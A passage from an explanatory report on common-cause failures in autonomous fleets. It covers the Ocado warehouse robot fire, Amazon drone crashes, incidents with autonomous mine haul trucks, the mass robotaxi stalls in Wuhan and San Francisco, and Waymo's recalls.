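Changing the rule to 4 metres would prevent the crash, but the robots would then stop 2 metres short of every parked trolley, including the ones they are supposed to collect. A sensor that measures how fast the gap is shrinking can distinguish a parked machine from an approaching one, but only if the robots detect each other in time, which they may not do at a blind corner.

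Central traffic assignment keeps robots from meeting. Software that tracks every robot divides the floor into segments, and a robot may enter a segment only after reserving it. If two robots request the same aisle, one gets it and the other waits outside. Each reservation must extend at least 2 metres ahead of the robot, plus a margin for errors in the robot's reported position. The robots still need their own sensors to detect obstacles the software doesn't track, such as a box that has fallen into the aisle. An error in the software's map affects the whole fleet.

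### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

Ocado, a British online grocer, uses robots that run on a grid above stacked boxes of groceries. On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out on the grid at its warehouse in Erith, London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision of three robots. The sprinklers came on and staff left the building.

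According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the brigade was called at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours later. It sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters. About 800 staff had already got out, and neither Ocado nor the brigade reported any injuries.

Ocado doesn't explain why the robots collided, so the fault could have been in the traffic software, in one robot's brakes or in something on the rails. The evidence that they collided is also Ocado's own statement. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021), published the day after that statement, reports that the fire brigade said the cause of the fire was still unclear.

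Ocado says that the Erith fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. It credits measures that slow the spread of fire, many of which it installed after a safety review in 2019. That year, according to The Grocer, a battery fault set a robot alight and the fire spread through the company's Andover warehouse. The Erith fire started with three robots rather than one, yet it did far less damage. Two fires are too few to prove that the new measures made the difference, but they suggest that the spread of a fire matters more than the number of robots that start it.

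Sprinklers are an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works even if the controller and the other safeguards have failed. They limited the fire but did not prevent the collision or the disruption. The site, which normally handled around 150,000 orders a week, was sending out orders again by 18 July, but only as a delivery base. The grid began filling orders again the following week. In its statement, Ocado does not mention any change to how the robots avoid each other.

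### Two drones and one crane

On the morning of 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. An independent website reproduces its findings on each drone, in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). They give the sequence but no probable cause:

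| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftop height and finds nothing in the way |
| 07:30–08:00 | A building crew erects a mobile crane 2 kilometres from the drones' base |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 45 metres west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Its data stop about 50 metres east of the crane |

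The planned route was about 60 metres above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane was about the same height. He felt the first impact, stopped work, and was assessing what had happened when the second drone hit. Both drones suffered substantial damage and a battery fire followed. The crane had paint marks. The NTSB recorded no injuries, but Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that one person was examined for smoke inhalation.

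This was a common-cause failure because both drones relied on the same morning scan, though they never came near each other. Amazon's crews normally made a second scan around midday, so an obstacle that appeared just after 07:00 could go unnoticed for about five hours. The crane had been up for almost two hours when the first drone reached it. Hourly scans would have detected this crane, but not one that went up ten minutes before a flight.

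The second crash was easier to prevent, because the second drone was still at its base for more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule holding all departures on a route whenever a drone on it stopped reporting would have kept the second drone on the ground. The rule would also delay deliveries every time a radio link dropped out, but a short delay does much less harm than another battery fire over a building site.

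*NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Amazon paused its Arizona flights on Thursday 2 October and said they would resume the next day. Amazon's corrective steps are less well documented. *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a news digest from Particle.news, says the company's internal review found no system fault and that it added visual inspections for moving obstructions. Both statements could be true, because a drone that follows its route correctly can still hit an obstacle missing from its map. But more inspections do not solve the seven-minute problem.

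### Shared flight plans and the US rule

Drones from different companies can avoid each other by sharing flight plans. Before take-off, an operator requests blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. One block might be 30 metres wide, run from 50 to 70 metres above the ground, and last from 09:47 to 09:50. A separation service compares the request with the plans it has already accepted. If an accepted plan uses any of that space during those three minutes, the new flight must wait or take another route. The blocks have to be larger than the drone's expected path, because wind can push the drone sideways or make it late.

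This works like aisle reservation, but in three dimensions. It has the same gap, because it doesn't account for obstacles that have no flight plan, such as cranes. The two Amazon drones would have passed a check of this kind, because they left nine minutes apart and neither shared its airspace with another aircraft.

Keeping drones apart matters more as they fly farther from the people responsible for them. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under Part 107, the current rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning out of sight of the pilot or a chain of observers. Amazon was flying under the rules for cargo airlines, with its own exemption. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission with a standard route to approval. According to Inside Unmanned Systems'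 *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, the proposal includes separation requirements, a ceiling of 400 feet (about 120 metres) and a requirement that drones launch only from access-controlled sites.

The FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026 and then refused to extend the comment period (FAA, 2026). On 10 July it sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews federal regulations, one of the last steps before publication. The final text was not yet public when *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported this five days later, so the ceiling and the separation requirements may differ from those proposed.

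### Haul trucks and the people around them

Western Australia's mine-safety regulator publishes summaries of incidents that mines report to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 involving autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of these, the most common type, a vehicle with a driver strayed into the path that the control system had assigned to an autonomous truck. The truck braked, but seven of the 18 still ended in a collision.

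One collision, at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in August 2014, injured a driver. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control-room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart, a tanker that wets the roads, was coming the other way. Its driver could follow the truck's path on a screen but was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go.

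The truck detected the cart while travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. A vehicle at that speed with the invented robots' brakes and reaction time would need about 36 metres to stop. The cart's driver had minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged. The regulator found that the causes included the mine's process for planning and assigning roads. The central software had assigned the truck a valid route, but only vehicles that took their roads from that software had received the change.

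Mines also separate people from machines by controlling who may enter an area. Underground mines usually keep everyone out of the areas where autonomous loaders work. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries involving these loaders and think this isolation is part of the reason. An open pit is harder to close because excavators, graders and water carts have to work beside the autonomous trucks. Vehicles with drivers may enter the autonomous zone if they carry equipment that sends their position to the control system, or if a vehicle with that equipment escorts them.

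A zone like this protects people only if its boundary is set correctly and followed. In 2018 somebody entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill rig, which then crossed a line of traffic cones into an area where people were working. At Jimblebar, drivers forgot to lock areas in the system that should have been closed, and trucks drove into them. WorkSafe Western Australia lists poor compliance with entry rules, including those for autonomous areas, in a safety bulletin on mine traffic.

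A 2019 collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales shows what can happen when only a procedure keeps other machines out of an autonomous machine's zone. Three partly autonomous dozers were pushing earth in separate slots, with no working collision-avoidance system. Machines with drivers were supposed to stay out of active slots, but an excavator entered one while the person supervising the dozers was dealing with a fault on another machine. The dozer in that slot reversed into the excavator, pushed it 1.5 metres sideways and kept hitting it as the dozer moved towards its programmed position. The dozer stopped after about 14 seconds, when it lost traction and its control system registered a fault. The excavator operator was unhurt.

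### Stopped trucks that start again

When an autonomous truck loses its radio connection, it stops. That is a reasonable fallback on a private mine road, more so than for a robotaxi on a public street, but several incidents happened when trucks started moving again.

The clearest account is *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), by the state's mines department, DMIRS, which describes a near miss in December 2019. A communications trailer failed and network coverage shrank. Some vehicles lost contact, so the system projected a safety bubble, an area other trucks had to keep out of, and two trucks nearby stopped. Both were still connected, but mine staff thought they had lost contact and could not move on their own, and sent two operators to drive them away by hand.

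Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles one by one. The operators were about to board when somebody deactivated the last vehicle, and the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, which pauses a truck only until the obstruction clears. They were safe to approach only in "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks show the mode, but the operators had not looked at them, and the trucks did not detect people about to board. DMIRS told mines to define which states are safe to approach, make those states recognisable from the ground, and assess the risk before letting staff override a safety control. It also asked for robust networks and suggested moving stranded trucks by remote control.

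Two collisions happened when stopped trucks began moving again. In October 2018 a worker restarted a stopped truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and the worker had no warning of this. In February 2019, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a reversing truck stopped when its connection dropped. According to a press account, when the connection came back, the truck detected another truck parked behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into it. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an error of some kind clearly occurred.

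A stop device carried by a person can protect someone on foot if the machines stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts them. The device is a radio transmitter with a button that stops every machine in range. It should also send a regular signal while the button is not pressed, so that the machines stop if the battery dies or the person walks out of range. A device that only paused the trucks would have left the two operators at risk of the trucks moving again when the network next changed.

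A truck still needs its full stopping distance after someone presses the stop button. If a worker takes two seconds to notice a truck approaching at 40 kilometres an hour and press the button, the truck travels 22 metres before it receives the signal. It then needs the same 36 metres to stop, for a total of almost 60. Calling the control room takes longer, though it can be enough for a slow machine. The workers who saw the drill rig cross the cones in 2018 radioed for a stop, and the rig halted about 15 metres from a drill with a person on board.

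### Water on the road

In ten of the 53 truck incidents, a truck lost grip on a wet road. Some followed rain, but in others a water cart had just sprayed the road, presumably to keep dust down. In July 2017 an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels began to slide. It braked to 9 kilometres an hour, left its programmed path, braked harder and slid into the earth bank at the side. The initial investigation indicated that the ramp had too much water on it, and data from the truck showed that the truck had worked as designed.

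Two routine jobs combined to cause the accident, as with the tank whose outlet closes while its inlet is open. The hard braking may have made it worse. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, point out that emergency braking may not be the best response once a truck is sliding, so a rule that treats braking as the safe choice can fail on a slippery road.

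Two of the slides ended with one autonomous truck hitting another. At Jimblebar in March 2019, an empty truck travelling at 14 kilometres an hour and a loaded one travelling at 27 collided in heavy rain, with no workers nearby. Mining Technology noted that the state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining contained little guidance on rain beyond suspending work "during adverse weather".

Drivers can see a wet road, slow down and warn each other by radio. The autonomous trucks in these incidents had traction control but could not detect the water, so someone in the pit had to report it and someone in the control room had to set a lower speed for that stretch. One controller told researchers that each controller oversees 25 trucks on average. Setting speeds centrally can slow every truck on a ramp at once, but only if the controller learns in time that the ramp is wet.

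### How autonomous haulage compares with staffed haulage

An incident rate can't be calculated from the 53 incidents because the regulator's summaries don't include the number of hours the trucks worked. The available comparisons come from mining companies' own records, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick compile three of them.

Outside researchers who analysed records from BHP's Jimblebar mine found that haul-truck incidents of all kinds fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over four financial years, 2014 to 2018, while BHP was introducing autonomous trucks. BHP later said that autonomous trucks had led to 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without them. Rio Tinto, another mining company, reported 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its staffed ones.

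Autonomous trucks did much better on all three figures, and only large errors could reverse that result. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to automation. A mine that rebuilds its traffic system may also improve its roads, training and supervision in the same four years. Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that they may differ from the company's other sites in more than automation. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also searched 91,957 US mining incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment, so the US data do not yet allow a comparison.

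The figures also count incidents rather than injuries. Autonomy probably reduces injuries further, because the trucks have no drivers to be hurt when they collide with each other. The people still at risk are those who work around the trucks. At Jimblebar, the machines that clean up around the excavators had the most incidents. The control system can switch the trucks' lane from one side of an excavator to the other, and dozer drivers who weren't watching their screens found trucks entering their work area.

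## Robotaxi fleets that stopped at the same time

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped on a single evening in San Francisco in December 2025, and the same happened in Wuhan three months later. Unlike a mine truck, a robotaxi that can't continue stops in public traffic, often with a passenger inside. Both run on specialised driving software rather than general-purpose language models.

### The Wuhan outage

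Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has its largest fleet in China in Wuhan. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts that fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of them stopped on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, reports that calls to the traffic police began at about 8:57 p.m. and that officers went out to work with Apollo Go's staff. In a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, one officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

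Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some had nowhere safe to go. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and after about half an hour he heard a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". His journey, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

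The screen in another passenger's car displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, according to FintecDaily, a Chinese news site. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, and got out. A third passenger told reporters that the emergency system repeatedly hung up and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to the Chinese portal ifeng. Apollo Go's own staff seem to have known little. One representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread fault, according to its article *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Another told Wang that the service had resumed, but on 1 April customer service confirmed that it was suspended across the city.

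The police reported no injuries, but it is less certain whether there were collisions. Press accounts of the police statement don't mention any, while Wang mentions online videos in which other vehicles ran into the back of stopped cars. A summary attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) also mentions minor collisions, but the site labels it as AI-generated. A July commentary on ifeng claims there were several rear-end collisions but doesn't name a source. Minor collisions don't always injure people, so the videos don't contradict the police report of no injuries, but nobody has published a confirmed count of collisions.

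The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause, which could mean anything from a crashed server to a bad software update. Outsiders offered more specific explanations. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. FintecDaily quotes an industry insider who thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. Both could be true, since a lost connection could have triggered the check. The July commentary states as fact that it did, again without a source.

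Lu's car moved off the main carriageway after the emergency system responded, so it could still drive. That is consistent with a problem outside the car, though one passenger's account is weak evidence.

On 2 April, a city transport official said the findings would be made public. On 5 September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the outage or what it had fixed.

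### A shared fault in a fleet of 1,000

The number of cars that stopped is better evidence than any of these guesses. Suppose each car in an invented fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of stalling for its own reasons, such as a failed sensor. The fleet then averages

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 stalls an hour,

or one every ten hours. Two or more cars stall in the same hour only about once in 200 hours, and a hundred in the same hour is practically impossible.

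Now suppose the cars never stall on their own but all depend on one server, which has the same 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of failing. When it fails, all 1,000 stop. This is a common-cause failure, like the ferry passengers' anti-theft devices, and it produces the same average:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stalls an hour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average stalls a year | 876 | 876 |
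| Average time between events | 10 hours | 10,000 hours, about 14 months |
| Cars stopped in each event | Almost always 1 | 1,000 |

A safety record of stalls per hour or per kilometre doesn't show the difference between the two fleets. It can even make the more dangerous one look safer, because the fleet with the shared fault has a 42% chance of going a year without a stall.

In Wuhan, at least 100 of roughly 1,000 cars stopped in one evening. Independent faults would not produce that many stops even if each car stalled a hundred times as often as in the example, so the stops must have had a common cause. It is less clear what happened to the rest of the fleet. Some cars may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only part of a shared system.

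An operator can limit the size of such an event by dividing the fleet. If ten servers each handle 100 cars, and each fails independently and as often as a single server would, a group of 100 cars stops about every six weeks. These events are ten times as frequent, and the average is still 0.1 stalls an hour. But recovery crews may be able to handle 100 stopped cars and not 1,000. Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, as Waymo did in a software recall after one of its cars encountered a flooded road.

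### Stopping as a fallback state

Stopping is usually a good fallback for a single car. A stationary car can't run anyone over, other drivers can go round it, and one employee can drive out to fetch it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when unsure.

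Stopping works if other traffic has room to pass and somebody is free to help. A hundred stopped cars can block traffic and leave nobody free to help. If a company has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour to reach and move a car, clearing 100 cars takes five hours. It takes longer if the stopped cars block the crews' route or each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the San Francisco blackout. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the control system treats every car separately.

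A car that stops on the hard shoulder leaves the lane open, but it needs working sensors and a gap in the traffic to get there. Zhu said that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A car with a broken steering motor can't do that, but one that has only lost its connection may be able to if its onboard software can finish the manoeuvre without help.

Engineers call an acceptable fallback state a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition should set a minimum standard for it. Without one, a company can count a pause in a live traffic lane as a safe outcome. He says a car that pauses there to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale. Level 4 is for systems that can reach a safe condition without a person taking over. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that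 a draft Chinese national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a failure of communications or remote assistance with their onboard systems, such as by stopping safely.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

In San Francisco, the shared cause was outside the fleet. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

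Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests remote assistance and waits at the intersection until a staff member elsewhere confirms that it can go. This normally takes little time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and some cars were left waiting at intersections.

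At first it wasn't clear that a shortage of staff was to blame. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks and pointed to the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff. Smith considered both explanations. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation, since requests can only queue if they arrive, though some cars may also have lost their connection. Koopman called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

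### How the queue grows

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue like this can form. A company has 70 assistants who each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, each of its 600 cars sends one request an hour. That is 10 requests a minute, which keeps only 5 assistants busy.

In a blackout, each car sends a request every three minutes, so the 600 cars send 200 a minute. The staff can answer only 140 a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute, even though the company has 14 times the staff it needs on an ordinary day.

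The backlog eventually levels off because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. If each car drives for three minutes between an answer and its next request, 420 cars will be moving and 180 standing still at any time, and each wait will last about 77 seconds. If the intersections are so chaotic that each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the staff can answer only 70 requests a minute. Then 390 of the 600 cars stand still, and each wait lasts more than five and a half minutes, over four times as long as before.

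Handling the original 200 requests a minute would take 100 assistants, 95 of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car sent a request every six minutes, the fleet would send 100 a minute, and the 70 assistants could keep up. Taking 200 cars off the road would also be enough, but those cars may first have to cross more dark intersections to reach a depot or a parking place. This may be why reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., even though Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

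Smith says that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can add to the delays caused by understaffing. For example, a car blocking a fire engine should get help before one waiting at an empty crossroads, but a queue that takes requests in order won't prioritize it.

Waymo's filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, which the city puts at up to 64. Waymo says that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that nobody can be certain which cars needed help without an expert review. The total also doesn't measure how much traffic the cars held up. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to disclose the total, citing trade secrets.

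### Fire engines and an ambulance

The best evidence of harm comes from the city. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments as well, describes three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department. Combined with Waymo's filing and a text message reported by Mass Transit (2026), it gives this sequence:

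| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals detected |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to spend time moving it |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo car |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
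| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo car is blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

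The ambulance's 40-minute delay is the most serious effect documented in either city, but the filing doesn't record whether it harmed a patient. At Grant Avenue, the first fire crew had arrived within four minutes, and the car blocked only an additional crew.

The city identified 42 reported robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. First responders recorded that they had moved robotaxis in at least four incidents, while Waymo said it knew of two. The city warns that its records probably miss many cases because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also says that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. This is more of a problem for general congestion than for these three cases, in which a particular car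 was in the way, though heavy traffic may have caused part of the ambulance's delay.

Waymo has a hotline for emergency services to call when one of its cars is in their way. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's emergency line was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

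The blackout had overloaded both the hotline and the remote assistants, so the hotline wasn't an independent layer of protection. The city had seen the hotline fail six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Firefighters and police officers can often move a stopped car, but that takes them away from other work when they are already short of time. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said at a hearing in March that they were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

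No published account links a death or injury to either outage. The largest danger, still hypothetical, is that hundreds of stopped cars could block fire engines and evacuation routes after a major earthquake. If the mobile networks had also failed, neither the cars nor the emergency crews could reach Waymo's staff. The city considers such an emergency foreseeable and points to the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake. The December blackout was mild by comparison, since most of the stopped cars eventually received an answer and drove on.

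### The Fourth of July stranding

On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes this to heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars were stuck so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some, and tow trucks removed others. Nobody reported an injury, but one car caught fire after driving over fireworks.

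Far fewer cars stopped than in December, and dark signals were not the problem. But stopping as a fallback has another weakness, which is that an electric car waiting with its computers running drains its battery. A car that could have driven away at 10 p.m. may need a tow truck by midnight. An operator needs to move cars out of an area before the roads fill, or at least send back the ones with the least charge first.

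### What Waymo and Baidu changed

Waymo has made two changes that directly address the December backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives cars there more information and should reduce the number of requests they send. In the invented example, this would be like going from one request every three minutes to one every six.

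The second change reduces the number of confirmation requests, which Waymo introduced as a precaution. A car that sends fewer requests relies more on its own software at intersections where other drivers may not be taking turns, and assistants have fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Waymo hasn't published figures on how often assistants told a car not to proceed, which would help outsiders judge the trade-off.

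Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and further training for first responders. San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo apologised for the disruption at the March hearing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's supervisors were not convinced the company's promises went far enough. The alert and the blackout marker would have done little on 4 July, when the cars had nowhere to go.

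Most of Baidu's known changes are ones passengers can see. 王 reports that the cars returned to cities such as Shenzhen and Chongqing with cards showing where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. These could help someone get out, but not someone like Lu, whose door opened onto fast traffic. The service returned gradually, and Wuhan was among the last cities to get it back. China had frozen new robotaxi permits in April. It began issuing them again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

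Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts, where a stopped car obstructs less traffic. This reduces the consequences of another outage even if the original fault remains. Until someone publishes the cause, only Baidu, and perhaps its regulators, can know whether the fault has been fixed.

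## How regulators contain driverless fleets

Baidu has not published the cause of the Wuhan outage, but a regulator can limit the damage from a fault before anyone has explained it. It can oversee a recall, stop issuing permits, set a technical standard that vehicles must meet, or restrict where the cars operate and how many are allowed. American regulators mainly used recalls and restrictions in 2026, and most of the public detail concerns Waymo. China reportedly froze new permits and then announced a standard.

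### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but slowed the car instead of stopping it. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt.

Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Manufacturers file Part 573 reports to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of safety defects. On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its internal Safety Board decided on a recall, and on 6 May Waymo filed the report, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

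By then the restriction had applied to every car for 16 days. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and waits for them to bring in their cars, but Waymo owns all of its cars and could change them remotely. The recall mainly put the hazard on the public record and required Waymo to describe a permanent repair. Waymo didn't have one yet, and NHTSA (2026) noted the missing remedy in its letter acknowledging the recall and asked for an amended report.

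The restriction keeps cars away from predicted floods but doesn't make a car stop at an unexpected one. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. Waymo then paused its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry based on press reports in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents. The recall concerned faster roads, so two cars stuck at city intersections don't prove that its restrictions failed. Fewer cars probably got stuck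 because Waymo had already reduced the fleet.

### Construction zones before and after a repair

A second fault recurred after a software repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' information about closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

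One passenger that month, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up when it reached construction signs and flashing lights. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The police chased the car, which eventually left the highway.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo gradually resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

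The incursions began again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

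The June repair reached every car, so the later incursions can't be blamed on cars that missed it. The repair may have made incursions rarer without ending them. The reports list 13 events before the repair and 11 after it, but comparing the two numbers requires knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. The fleet had also grown by 18%, from the 3,791 vehicles covered by the May recall to the 4,488 covered by the November recalls.

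Waymo issued two recalls in November, each covering all 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and its only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways until Waymo is confident they can handle closures. The other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

This second fault resembles an older one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The two faults may have separate causes in the software, but in both the car stopped correctly and became dangerous when it started moving again. The same was true of the haul trucks that started moving while two operators stood beside them.

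| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Restarting too early near school buses | About 3,000 | New software on every car |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping at floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Weather and map restrictions, with a permanent repair in development |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software on every driverless car by 29 June |
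| November 2026 (one of two) | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, as an interim measure |

### How shared software spreads faults and repairs

Waymo reported in both the flood and the construction-zone filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A software fault is present in every car that runs the software, whereas a faulty batch of brake pads affects only the cars that received it. Cars with the software fault behave normally until they meet the conditions that trigger it, as the seven cars did in the Bay Area on a single day.

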